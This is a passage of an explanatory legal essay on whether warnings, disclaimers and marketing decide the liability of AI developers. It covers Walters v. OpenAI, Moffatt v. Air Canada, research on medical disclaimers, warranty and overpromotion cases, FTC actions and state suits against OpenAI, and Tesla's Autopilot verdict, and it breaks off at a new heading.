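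### States where a warning counts for more

According to the newer Restatement, courts have overwhelmingly rejected comment j, but it survives in some places. Oregon's legislature, for example, has told courts to interpret the state's product liability statute in line with the comments to section 402A, including comment j. The judges in Hood, applying Maryland law, also rejected the injured man's design claim, reasoning that a manufacturer has no duty to predict that customers will disobey clear safety warnings.

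California takes an intermediate position, which matters for the ChatGPT cases there. A 1997 case that Hecht cited involved a household cleaner that contained hydrofluoric acid, although a safer formula was available. A California appeals court held that the jury could consider the warnings on the bottle when deciding whether the design was too dangerous. The judges reasoned that nobody can sensibly assess the risk of a power saw or a garden pesticide without its instructions. OpenAI can therefore ask a California jury to consider its warnings, but it cannot expect the warnings to end the case.

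### Walters v. OpenAI

Warnings have already helped an AI developer win a lawsuit, though not one about an injury. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. When he pasted in passages from the complaint, ChatGPT summarised them accurately. When he gave it a link to the whole document, ChatGPT first said it could not access the internet, but after he tried twice more it invented a complaint accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, found within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

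Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial, on three independent grounds.

| Ground | Why Walters lost | Part played by the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | A reader in Riehl's position could not reasonably have taken the output as fact | Central, together with Riehl's own knowledge |
| Fault | Walters did not show that OpenAI was careless or knew the output was probably false | Supporting evidence of OpenAI's care |
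| Damages | Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual loss | None |

The first ground rests on Georgia law's requirement that people could reasonably understand a statement "as describing actual facts about the plaintiff", as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains. OpenAI had repeatedly warned users about false answers, and Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes invented things. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) adds that ChatGPT had stated that it could not open the link and that its knowledge ended in September 2021, well before the foundation filed its lawsuit. The judge therefore relied on much more than a general notice that AI makes mistakes.

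Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, argued that OpenAI's warnings proved the company knew its output was unreliable. He compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins every story with "I don't know if this is true or not". He also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". Cason was not persuaded, because knowing that a system can make mistakes is different from knowing that a particular answer is probably false, and Walters had no evidence that OpenAI knew the latter. He had also not tried to rebut OpenAI's expert, who called its efforts to reduce errors industry-leading.

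Commentators disagree about how much the ruling matters. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the case was too weak to draw much from, but points out that if general disclaimers are enough to prevent liability, there is no point in bringing such claims. AEI welcomes the result because it encourages developers both to warn users and to reduce errors. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that courts will keep giving disclaimers as much weight, because as people come to trust AI more, it becomes harder to assume that a reasonable user would disbelieve the answer.

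The reasoning about meaning is unlikely to apply to physical injury. Defamation depends on what a reader understands a statement to mean, so a warning can stop the claimant from proving part of the claim. But if someone takes a dangerous dose that a chatbot recommended, they are harmed even if a reasonable reader would have doubted the answer. The warning may still show that the user was partly at fault, but under comment l the court would also ask whether the developer could have built a safer system. The facts would usually differ too, because someone hurt by following a chatbot's advice has normally believed it, whereas Riehl disbelieved the answer and nothing happened.

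The ruling on negligence helps OpenAI a little more. Cason rejected the argument that a company is careless merely because it releases a chatbot it knows will make mistakes, since under that rule even a careful developer could never operate one. A claimant in an injury case can avoid this problem by identifying a specific safeguard that a reasonable developer would have added.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

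Air Canada lost a claim over incorrect information its chatbot gave a customer, even though its website also had the correct information. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died in November 2022. It replied that he could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already travelled. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with the airline's actual rule, that it would not consider requests after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied for the discount, which the airline refused.

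Moffatt took Air Canada to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, and argued that he had relied on the airline's chatbot. Air Canada replied that he could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its site. Christopher Rivers, who decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), rejected this defence. He said the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or why they "should have to double-check" what they found there. He also called it "a remarkable submission" that the airline was not liable for what its chatbot said. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

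The decision does not show that a disclaimer would have failed. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy of them, so Rivers held only that the airline had not proved that defence. He did not mention any warning on the chatbot. The decision concerned a small claim about money under Canadian law, and courts elsewhere do not have to follow it.

Still, the decision is easy to reconcile with Walters. Riehl had several specific reasons to doubt what he read, while Moffatt was asking a company about its own policy and had no reason to doubt the answer. Both results depended partly on what someone in that position could reasonably believe, and a link to a page with the correct policy did not change what Moffatt believed. A clear notice beside the reply, telling customers to confirm fares before booking, would have given Air Canada a better argument.

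### Whether AI models still give medical warnings

A warning cannot influence a user who never sees it. Researchers usually call any cautionary notice in or beside an AI system's answer a "disclaimer", and most of the notices they study are warnings in the legal sense. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often such notices appeared in answers about health. Between February and April 2025, they asked models from OpenAI, xAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek 500 medical questions, three times each. The questions came from common internet searches and covered emergencies, medicines, mental health, symptoms and test results.

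The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 never gave one. Across all the years, disclaimers were more common in answers about symptoms (14.1%) and mental health (12.6%) than in answers about emergencies (4.8%) or medicines (2.5%), although mistakes about emergencies and medicines can be especially dangerous.

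The researchers also showed the models 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs. They report that the share of responses with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their other results. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from 2025, gave a disclaimer for 68.8% of the chest X-rays and about 26% of the other images. A simple average of the four models would be about 10%, which is still a decline from 2023, but a smaller one than reported.

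The study probably understates how much caution users saw. Sharma and colleagues counted as disclaimers only statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. "I suggest you consult your physician" did not count, although it may be the more useful warning because it tells people what to do. The researchers also accessed the models through developer interfaces, so they would have missed any permanent notice on a chatbot's own page. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, and by December 2026 all the models in the study were old.

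Even so, the decline matters legally, because if a model stops giving a medical warning with its answers, the only warning left is in the developer's terms, where users are least likely to see it.

### Whether users heed AI disclaimers

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, the best controlled test of a disclaimer, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) randomly assigned 400 people to four groups. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was wrong about half the time, and answered again. One group saw a reminder under every piece of advice to verify it, because the model might not have complete information about their context.

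A good disclaimer should make people reject wrong advice without making them reject right advice. On the logic questions, the reminder was the only one of the three interventions that did this. The other two were highlighting words the model was unsure about and giving the reasoning without the final answer. In the jar task, people who saw the reminder followed the advice less closely but were no better at telling good advice from bad. Their final answers were not significantly more accurate in either task than those of people who saw no reminder.

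This is modest evidence that disclaimers can work under favourable conditions. Participants had to answer first on their own, could earn a small bonus for accuracy, and saw the reminder only four times. Bo and colleagues warn that the effect may fade as people get used to the reminder, and someone who uses a chatbot every day will see it hundreds of times.

*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) came closer to the situation in an injury lawsuit. Participants in the study, 115 in all, read 15 short medical conversations with a chatbot, on problems such as chest pain and a child's fever, and were asked what they would do. With a disclaimer, 50.4% to 88.7% said they would seek a second opinion, depending on the conversation. Without one, the range was similar, from about 41% to about 88%.

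The highest figure with a disclaimer came from a conversation where the chatbot told someone to ignore their heartburn because it "is never dangerous", then added that this was no substitute for a professional opinion. Since 76.5% of participants thought the advice was inaccurate, many of them probably wanted a second opinion because of the advice, not the disclaimer. They were worse at spotting other errors, and more than a third accepted inaccurate advice about a headache with disturbed vision. The study cannot isolate the effect of disclaimers, because their wording varied and the researchers did not randomise the conversations or test every combination of accuracy, tone and disclaimer. It also measured only what people said they would do.

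Courts look closely at how prominent a disclaimer is, but *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) found that placement had no statistically significant effect on how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. In the study, 52 people gave 378 responses to short passages about finance, health and AI. The passages had no disclaimer, a small or bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average influence rating was 3.40 for bold text and 3.12 for passages with no disclaimer.

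That last number suggests that the question did not measure influence well, since people were reporting the effect of something they had not seen. The sample was also small and highly educated, so the null result does not show that placement is unimportant. Todkar argues that disclaimers can backfire by making an AI system seem honest and therefore trustworthy. This is plausible, but the evidence is a few written comments.

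Changing an AI model's answer may work better than adding a caution to it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI model. Adding sources to the model's answers made people rely more on the correct answers and less on the incorrect ones. Adding explanations made them rely more on both.

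A developer could use the weaker results to defend against a failure-to-warn claim, by arguing that a better notice would not have changed what the user did. But that argument would undermine its defence to a design claim. If users ignore warnings, much of the risk remains despite the warning, and under comment l the developer then has to explain why it did not adopt a safer design. A claimant could propose showing sources as a safer design, but would still need evidence that it would have prevented their injury.

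## What advertising does to the fine print

Advertising can show what a product is for, as the Jeep commercials did in Leichtamer, but it can also defeat a disclaimer directly. A specific claim may become a promise that an "as is" clause cannot cancel. Heavy promotion may lead people to ignore a warning that would otherwise have been adequate. A misleading advertisement can violate consumer-protection law even if the seller corrects it in the terms.

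### When an advertisement becomes a promise

Under section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a factual claim on a label or in a catalogue can create an express warranty, just as a claim in the contract can, if it is part of the basis of the bargain. Sellers often make such claims and then disclaim all warranties in the contract. Subsection (1) of the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-316*, which uses the Code's standard wording, requires courts to interpret the warranty and the disclaimer "wherever reasonable as consistent with each other". If no reasonable interpretation makes them consistent, the disclaimer is "inoperative".

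Suppose a shop advertises a coat as waterproof. If its terms state only that the coat may not suit mountaineering, a court can give effect to both statements, and the coat just has to keep out rain. But if the terms disclaim all warranties, they conflict with the advertisement, and the shop's promise of a waterproof coat still stands. The same clause can remove the implied warranties, because the shop never stated them. A disclaimer can therefore defeat one warranty claim and fail against another in the same lawsuit.

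### Hauter v. Zogarts

In 1966 Louise Hauter bought a "Golfing Gizmo" from a catalogue as a Christmas present for her 13-year-old son, Fred. The player drove two pegs into the lawn and stretched an elastic cord between them. A 21-foot cotton cord tied a golf ball to the elastic, so the ball sprang back after each shot. The label on the carton included an instruction to hit the ball "with full power" and the claim "Completely Safe Ball Will Not Hit Player."

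The following July, Fred set up the device in his front yard according to the instructions and took a normal swing. According to a safety engineer, his club caught the cord, and the ball looped over it and struck him on the temple. He suffered brain damage.

A jury found for the manufacturer and the catalogue company, but the trial judge overrode the verdict. In *Hauter v. Zogarts* (1975), Justice Tobriner of the Supreme Court of California upheld the judge's decision. The sellers had argued that the Gizmo was completely safe only for someone who hit the ball properly. Tobriner pointed out that they sold it to beginners, who rarely hit the ball properly, and that their own instructions explained what a bad shot would look like. The claim had to be judged by what a customer would reasonably have believed, not by what the sellers meant. A developer would have a similar problem if it told people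 without lawyers that its legal assistant was accurate, then argued that the claim applied only to users who could check the citations.

The sellers also argued that a drawing of a golfer using the Gizmo correctly limited their promise. Tobriner held that a seller needs clear words to put a particular risk on the buyer, and that disclaimers "give way to words of warranty" unless the parties clearly agreed otherwise. He quoted the 1966 case about mislabelled tomato seed: "A unilateral nonwarranty cannot be tacked onto a contract containing a warranty." He didn't need this reasoning, since the sellers had no written disclaimer, but it follows the wording of section 2-316(1).

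Tobriner left open whether a customer must have relied on the claim. Under the Code's official comments, a seller's statements count as part of the bargain unless the seller proves otherwise, and some commentators think reliance no longer matters. Fred had read the label and remembered its promise of safety, so he would have won under either view. A customer who never saw the advertisement might lose in a court that still requires reliance.

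The court also found the sellers liable for misrepresentation under section 402B of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which covers physical harm to a consumer who justifiably relies on a seller's false public statement about an important fact. The section applies even if the seller believed the statement and had no contract with the consumer, so a warranty disclaimer is a poor defence. But section 402B, like the Code's sales rules, covers goods, and an online chatbot may fall outside both.

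### Puffery and merger clauses

US courts use the term "puffery" for praise that is too vague to count as a promise. Tobriner thought this probably covered the Gizmo catalogue's claim that buyers would "be challenging Jack Nicklaus" after a few hours. He collected examples from older cases of statements that counted as puffery and statements that didn't.

| Puffery | Statement of fact |
|---|---|
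| A jukebox was a "good machine" | A vaporiser was "safe" and "practically foolproof" |
| An artificial fingernail kit was "wonderful" | Tyres were "safe" within stated limits |
| A mobile home would "last a lifetime" | A car's windscreen was "shatterproof" |

The windscreen example comes from a 1932 case in CALI's *Express Warranty*. A pebble hit the windscreen of a new Ford, and the driver lost his left eye to flying glass. He said that Ford and its dealer had told him the glass would not shatter.

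The main difference is whether anyone could check the claim. A buyer can test whether glass shatters by hitting it with a pebble, but can't test whether a fingernail kit is wonderful. The distinction is not entirely consistent, since "last a lifetime" sounds easier to check than "safe". Courts seem to take claims about safety more seriously than claims about quality, which is sensible because a customer who believes a false safety claim might get hurt. Tobriner also noted that courts had been narrowing the puffery defence, partly because sellers had learned to phrase factual claims as opinions.

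A seller can also try to exclude its advertising with a merger clause, which states that the written contract is the whole agreement. Section 2-316(1) is subject to the Code's parol evidence rule, which broadly stops either side from using earlier statements to contradict a written contract that both meant to be final. If the rule keeps out the advertisement, the court has no promise to weigh against the disclaimer.

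Merger clauses are common in online terms, and a company that negotiated its contract will struggle to get around one. A consumer has a better chance, because she can argue that she never intended a page of terms to replace what she had just read on the product page. The parol evidence rule also does not exclude evidence of fraud. It covers only statements made before or when the agreement was made, so it would not exclude a statement that a developer displayed in its chatbot months after she signed up.

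### Stevens v. Parke, Davis

A company can give an adequate warning and then undo it through its sales campaign. Lawyers call this overpromotion. The claimant argues that the company failed to warn people effectively, so does not need to identify a false promise.

Phyllis Stevens, a 38-year-old mother of three, had a chronic lung condition. In 1964 her surgeon, Dr Beland, operated on her and then prescribed the antibiotic Chloromycetin six times to guard against infection. The drug sometimes stops the bone marrow from making enough blood cells. This happened to Stevens, and she died of pneumonia on Christmas Day 1965.

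The manufacturer, Parke, Davis, had warned doctors about the danger. From 1952 the Food and Drug Administration required a label stating that the drug might cause blood disorders and that blood tests were essential. In July 1952 the company wrote to 200,000 physicians, according to the California Court of Appeal's *Love v. Wolf*, an earlier case about the same drug. From 1961 each package included a longer warning against using the drug for minor infections or to prevent infection. But the package went to the pharmacist, and Beland testified that he did not have access to that warning.

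The family's evidence in the Supreme Court of California's *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co* (1973) concerned how the company sold the drug:

- Its salesmen visited doctors to promote Chloromycetin without mentioning the danger, although they apparently left brochures that did.
- Management told the salesmen in a letter that regulators had cleared the drug "with no restrictions" on the range of diseases it could treat.
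- The company gave doctors calendars and rulers that carried the drug's name but no warning.
- It ran full-page journal advertisements that did not mention side effects. The FDA required warnings only in advertisements that recommended specific uses and doses.
- The 1962 edition of a standard drug reference book carried the company's description of Chloromycetin without any warning.

Justice Sullivan, writing for a unanimous court, held that overpromotion can weaken or even cancel out an adequate warning by persuading doctors to disregard it. Following the FDA's directions did not necessarily protect the company. He quoted a Pennsylvania decision about the same drug, in which the judges reasoned that if salesmen could explain a product well, they could also have conveyed a warning well.

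Causation was harder to prove. Beland testified that he already knew the drug could kill, and he could not remember any specific information he had received directly from Parke, Davis. The company therefore argued that his own negligence had caused the death. Sullivan replied that the jury did not have to believe Beland. Drug salesmen had visited him, he read journals that carried the advertisements, and another physician testified that the promotion had "played a role" in unjustified prescriptions. Even if Beland did know the danger, the company could have foreseen that its campaign would lead doctors to prescribe the drug anyway, which Sullivan called "the desired result." The court reinstated the jury's award of $400,000 against the company and Beland, which the trial judge had wanted to reduce to less than $65,000.

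There was little evidence that advertising influenced Beland, and a stricter court might want proof that he had relied on a particular claim. Courts have also applied the overpromotion rule mostly to prescription drugs, where a doctor decides what the patient takes. But Sullivan's reasoning could help a user who relied on a chatbot despite knowing that chatbots make mistakes. The user would argue that the developer knew this too, but spent heavily on persuading people to rely on the answers. The best evidence would be documents like the letters to the salesmen, such as internal messages about how to overcome customers' doubts.

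### The Federal Trade Commission's test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, can act against a deceptive advertisement before anyone is hurt. Its 1983 Policy Statement on Deception sets three conditions:

- The company makes a statement, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead consumers.
- A consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances would be likely to misunderstand.
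- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do.

The FTC considers the overall impression an advertisement creates, and it does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. It generally ignores exaggeration that ordinary consumers would not take seriously.

Fine print rarely protects a company under this test. According to the 1983 statement, accurate information in the text may not correct a false headline, because a reasonable person may read only the headline. In its 2013 guidance on online advertising, the FTC added that a disclosure can qualify a claim but cannot correct a false one. For example, a legal service could add "available in 12 states" to an advertisement to show who can use it. But if the advertisement promises a lawyer's work, a clause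 in the terms denying that the service gives legal advice does not make the promise true.

### DoNotPay and Workado

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to an online service that it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". It told customers they could "sue for assault without a lawyer", and offered to check a small business's website for legal violations using only an email address. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to assess the quality of its legal features.

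DoNotPay settled without admitting the allegations, and the FTC finalised its order in February 2025. The company had to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It must also stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. A new disclaimer would not count as evidence, but the company can keep selling the service if it advertises it more modestly. Because of the settlement, no judge tested the FTC's allegations or considered whether the company's terms might have helped its defence.

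Later in 2025 the FTC finalised an order against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing put its accuracy at 53% on general text, little better than chance. Workado's numerical claim was simpler to check than DoNotPay's, which required first deciding what "robot lawyer" meant.

The FTC's interest in AI companies also depends on who runs the agency. In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The case concerned the tool's ability to generate fake reviews, not Rytr's advertising, so setting aside the order does not suggest that the FTC has abandoned its test for deceptive claims.

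### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

Many states have used their own consumer-protection laws against OpenAI in 2026. Florida sued the company and Sam Altman in June. On 14 October eight more states sued: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the eight complaints share lawyers and long passages of text, but each state filed in its own courts. Texas also sued in October (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*), and California sued in November over allegedly deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026).

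The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI said its products were safe when they were harmful. They also accuse it of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". As evidence of a false image of safety, they cite the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings, OpenAI's nonprofit status, and an allegedly broken pledge to use more of its computing power for safety research. They say the company also misled people about how well it tested ChatGPT, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

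Florida goes through the marketing in more detail. Its complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT is "built with safety in mind", followed by the words "Not so", as Mediaweek's *ChatGPT's day in court* describes. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also cites:

- Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket"
- a claim that ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on realistic data science tasks
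- advertisements in which ChatGPT helps to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business
- social media posts that present it as a way to manage healthcare
- messages assuring parents that it is safe for teenagers.

Florida alleges that the advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. It defines deception as something "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to the consumer's detriment, which is almost exactly the FTC's definition.

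Some of these statements are more useful to the states than others. The data science claim is specific, but OpenAI may be able to support it with test results. "Built with safety in mind" describes the company's intentions more than the product, so OpenAI could call it puffery. The claim about experts sounds like a boast, but people might reasonably take it to mean that the answers are as good as an expert's. The allegation about testing could be more serious, because how much testing a company did is a matter of fact.

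The states say less about OpenAI's terms. Florida calls them "take-it-or-leave-it" and alleges that they don't give consumers a reasonable opportunity to understand how ChatGPT works, which it argues helps make the company's practices unconscionable. Under Florida law, unconscionability also requires unreasonably one-sided terms. Florida's argument is weaker on this point because it complains about misleading safety claims and missing safeguards but doesn't identify a one-sided clause. Iowa's petition accuses OpenAI of failing to provide proper warnings or restrictions, particularly for minors, according to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026).

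In a statement quoted in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" but that "no system can be perfect". It said that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over and that teenagers mostly use it for learning and similar purposes. It also repeated the parental-permission rule it had cited against the Raines, but a rule in the terms does not correct an advertisement that reassured parents.

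The company's newer safeguards may help it more. In August it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, and AsiaOne notes that all the incidents in the October suits may have happened before then. The states doubt that the new version is any safer. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, said in October that some of the teen version's protections did not work as intended.

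OpenAI's liability caps are little use against these suits because the states never accepted its terms. Florida can also seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, regardless of what the user paid or lost, and a violation counts as wilful if the company should have known its conduct was deceptive. But the states still have to prove their allegations. Florida asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September, and Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the case as undecided.

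### Two slogans for the same app

The developer of a hypothetical health app could advertise it with either of two slogans: "Catches 99% of dangerous drug interactions" or "Health answers you can feel good about". In its terms, the developer offers the app "as is" and says it is not for medical use. The developer also puts a small notice under each answer saying that AI can make mistakes. A customer asks whether she can take two medicines together, the app answers yes, and she ends up in hospital. Independent tests later show that the app catches only 80% of dangerous combinations. The table applies if a court would treat the app as goods.

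| Legal test | "Catches 99% of dangerous drug interactions" | "Health answers you can feel good about" |
|---|---|---|
| Express warranty | A promise, which the "as is" clause does not cancel | Puffery, so no promise |
| Overpromotion | Can undermine the notice | Can undermine the notice if the campaign is heavy enough |
| Deceptive advertising | Deceptive, because the figure is false and matters to buyers | Probably not deceptive by itself |

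The customer still needs the test results to win a claim based on the specific slogan. The Gizmo's sellers said that the ball would not hit the player, so one accident was enough to prove them wrong. But an app that catches 99% of dangerous combinations still misses one in every hundred, and hers could have been that one. She can prove that the developer broke its promise because the tests show that the app misses 20 in every hundred.

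The vague slogan is more useful to her in an overpromotion claim, where she doesn't have to show that it was false. Parke, Davis's rulers and calendars carried only Chloromycetin's name, but they still counted as evidence that the company's promotion had made its warning ineffective. One slogan would not be enough. She would need to show a sustained campaign that encouraged people to trust the app with medical decisions, and some evidence that the campaign influenced her.

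Vague wording also might not protect the developer if the rest of the advertisement implies a specific claim. Suppose "Health answers you can feel good about" appears over a video of someone asking the app about two bottles of pills and then taking a pill from each. Viewers may reasonably conclude that the app can be trusted to check medicines, and the FTC could treat that implied claim as deceptive.

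## Tesla's driver-assistance cases

Tesla has sold software as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" while telling drivers, on the screen and in the manual, that they must stay in control of the car. Juries and regulators have examined this conflict between marketing and instructions more fully than any similar conflict in software.

### What Tesla sold and what it told drivers

Autopilot in the 2019 Model S combined Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which managed the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving, a more expensive package, can also change lanes, respond to traffic lights and make turns. Engineers class both as "Level 2" systems, which means the driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible for the car.

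Tesla's marketing gave a different impression. One commercial said that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". In 2016 Elon Musk, the chief executive, called autonomous driving "basically a solved problem" and said the car would brake even for "an alien spaceship". In 2017 he predicted that in about two years owners would be able to sleep in their moving cars. From 2021 Tesla's website described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

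In the owner's manual, Tesla told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways and other roads with limited access, and to pay full attention while using it. It warned that ignoring these instructions could cause death. Each time a driver switched Autosteer on, the screen displayed a message to keep their hands on the wheel and be prepared to take over.

### The Key Largo crash

George McGee bought a Model S in early 2019, partly to help with the 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo. On 25 April he was using Autopilot on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour because the road was not a highway, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

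The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had been watching. In three months Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention, and he had often got it back by pulling over, putting the car in park and driving off again. It had already locked him out once on that trip, and he was one warning chime away from a second lockout.

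The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not sound an alert or brake. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard had displayed a message to McGee that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled the emergency brakes.

### The ruling before trial

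Angulo and Benavides's family sued Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*, which Judge Beth Bloom heard in the federal trial court in Miami. In her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), she dismissed the claims for manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation. She let a jury hear the claims for defective design and failure to warn, and the request for punitive damages.

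The misrepresentation claim failed because neither victim had relied on anything Tesla said, but the marketing still mattered to the failure-to-warn claim. Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn McGee because everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision. Given what Tesla and Musk had said, a jury could find that this danger was not obvious to an ordinary buyer. The test was what a reasonable person would know, so it didn't matter that there was no evidence McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's claims. McGee had thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would stop for a parked car.

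Tesla's warnings did not end the case either. Bloom treated the on-screen messages as instructions, not warnings, because they did not mention injury or death. The manual did mention them, in wording that appeared accurate and clear, but McGee had never read it. In Florida, failing to read a warning normally defeats a failure-to-warn claim. But the manual was on the touchscreen, and the plaintiffs' expert said its warnings were hard to get to, so the jury could decide whether Tesla was to blame for McGee not reading them.

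The design claim was partly about Tesla's software, which let drivers use Autosteer on roads like Card Sound Road even though Tesla told them not to. The plaintiffs said General Motors already "geofenced" its rival system, Super Cruise, so that it worked only on suitable roads. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, federal accident investigators had recommended that manufacturers build in such limits. Tesla replied that industry guidance left the choice of road to the driver. The 45-mile-an-hour limit makes that reply less persuasive, since the software could evidently tell that the car was not on a highway.

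Causation was the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. Their experts accepted that a geofence would not have stopped McGee from speeding, and that he might have reached for his phone in any car. One of them, Mary Cummings, had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers. A survey Tesla commissioned in Germany found that 47 of 675 drivers, about 7%, thought the car could drive itself. Bloom still left causation to the jury, mainly because McGee had testified that he expected the car to avoid the collision.

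### The verdict

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, with $70 million for Angulo and the rest for Benavides's family. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), Bloom had told the jurors that gross negligence, one of the grounds for punitive damages, meant "a conscious disregard or indifference" to people's lives or safety.

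| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total compensatory damages | $129 million |
| McGee's share (67%), which Tesla does not owe | about $86.4 million |
| Tesla's share (33%) | about $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages, against Tesla alone | $200 million |
| Total Tesla owes | about $242.6 million |

News reports round the total to $243 million. The plaintiffs had sued McGee separately and settled with him, as Fortune (2025) reported before the trial.

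### The appeal

Before the trial, Tesla refused to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026). After the verdict, Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn it, order a new trial or reduce the damages. Tesla argued that no car in 2019 would have stopped while the driver was pressing the accelerator. It also said that Musk's predictions about future cars had distracted the jury from what the 2019 model could do.

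Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

Business groups support Tesla. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict punishes a manufacturer for adding one safety feature without adding several more, so manufacturers will add fewer. It also points out that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may stop for no reason and be hit from behind. That is a fair objection to one of the plaintiffs' three proposed design changes, but it does not apply to a geofence, which would have made McGee steer for himself.

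Most of the money at stake is punitive damages. Tesla relies on a February 2025 decision by a Florida appeals court, which held that another Autopilot crash did not justify punitive damages because the system was state of the art. Bloom had distinguished that case before the trial, saying it lacked the evidence in hers about what Tesla knew and what other manufacturers had achieved.

Tesla also says that Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, and that only its own share of the compensatory damages counts. That would reduce the $200 million punitive award to about $128 million. If the court instead counted the full $129 million in compensatory damages, the cap would be $387 million and would not reduce the award.

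In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least apply the lower cap, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. The month before, Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI over the company's safety claims.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and it appears to be still undecided in December 2026.

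### Why Tesla won earlier trials in California

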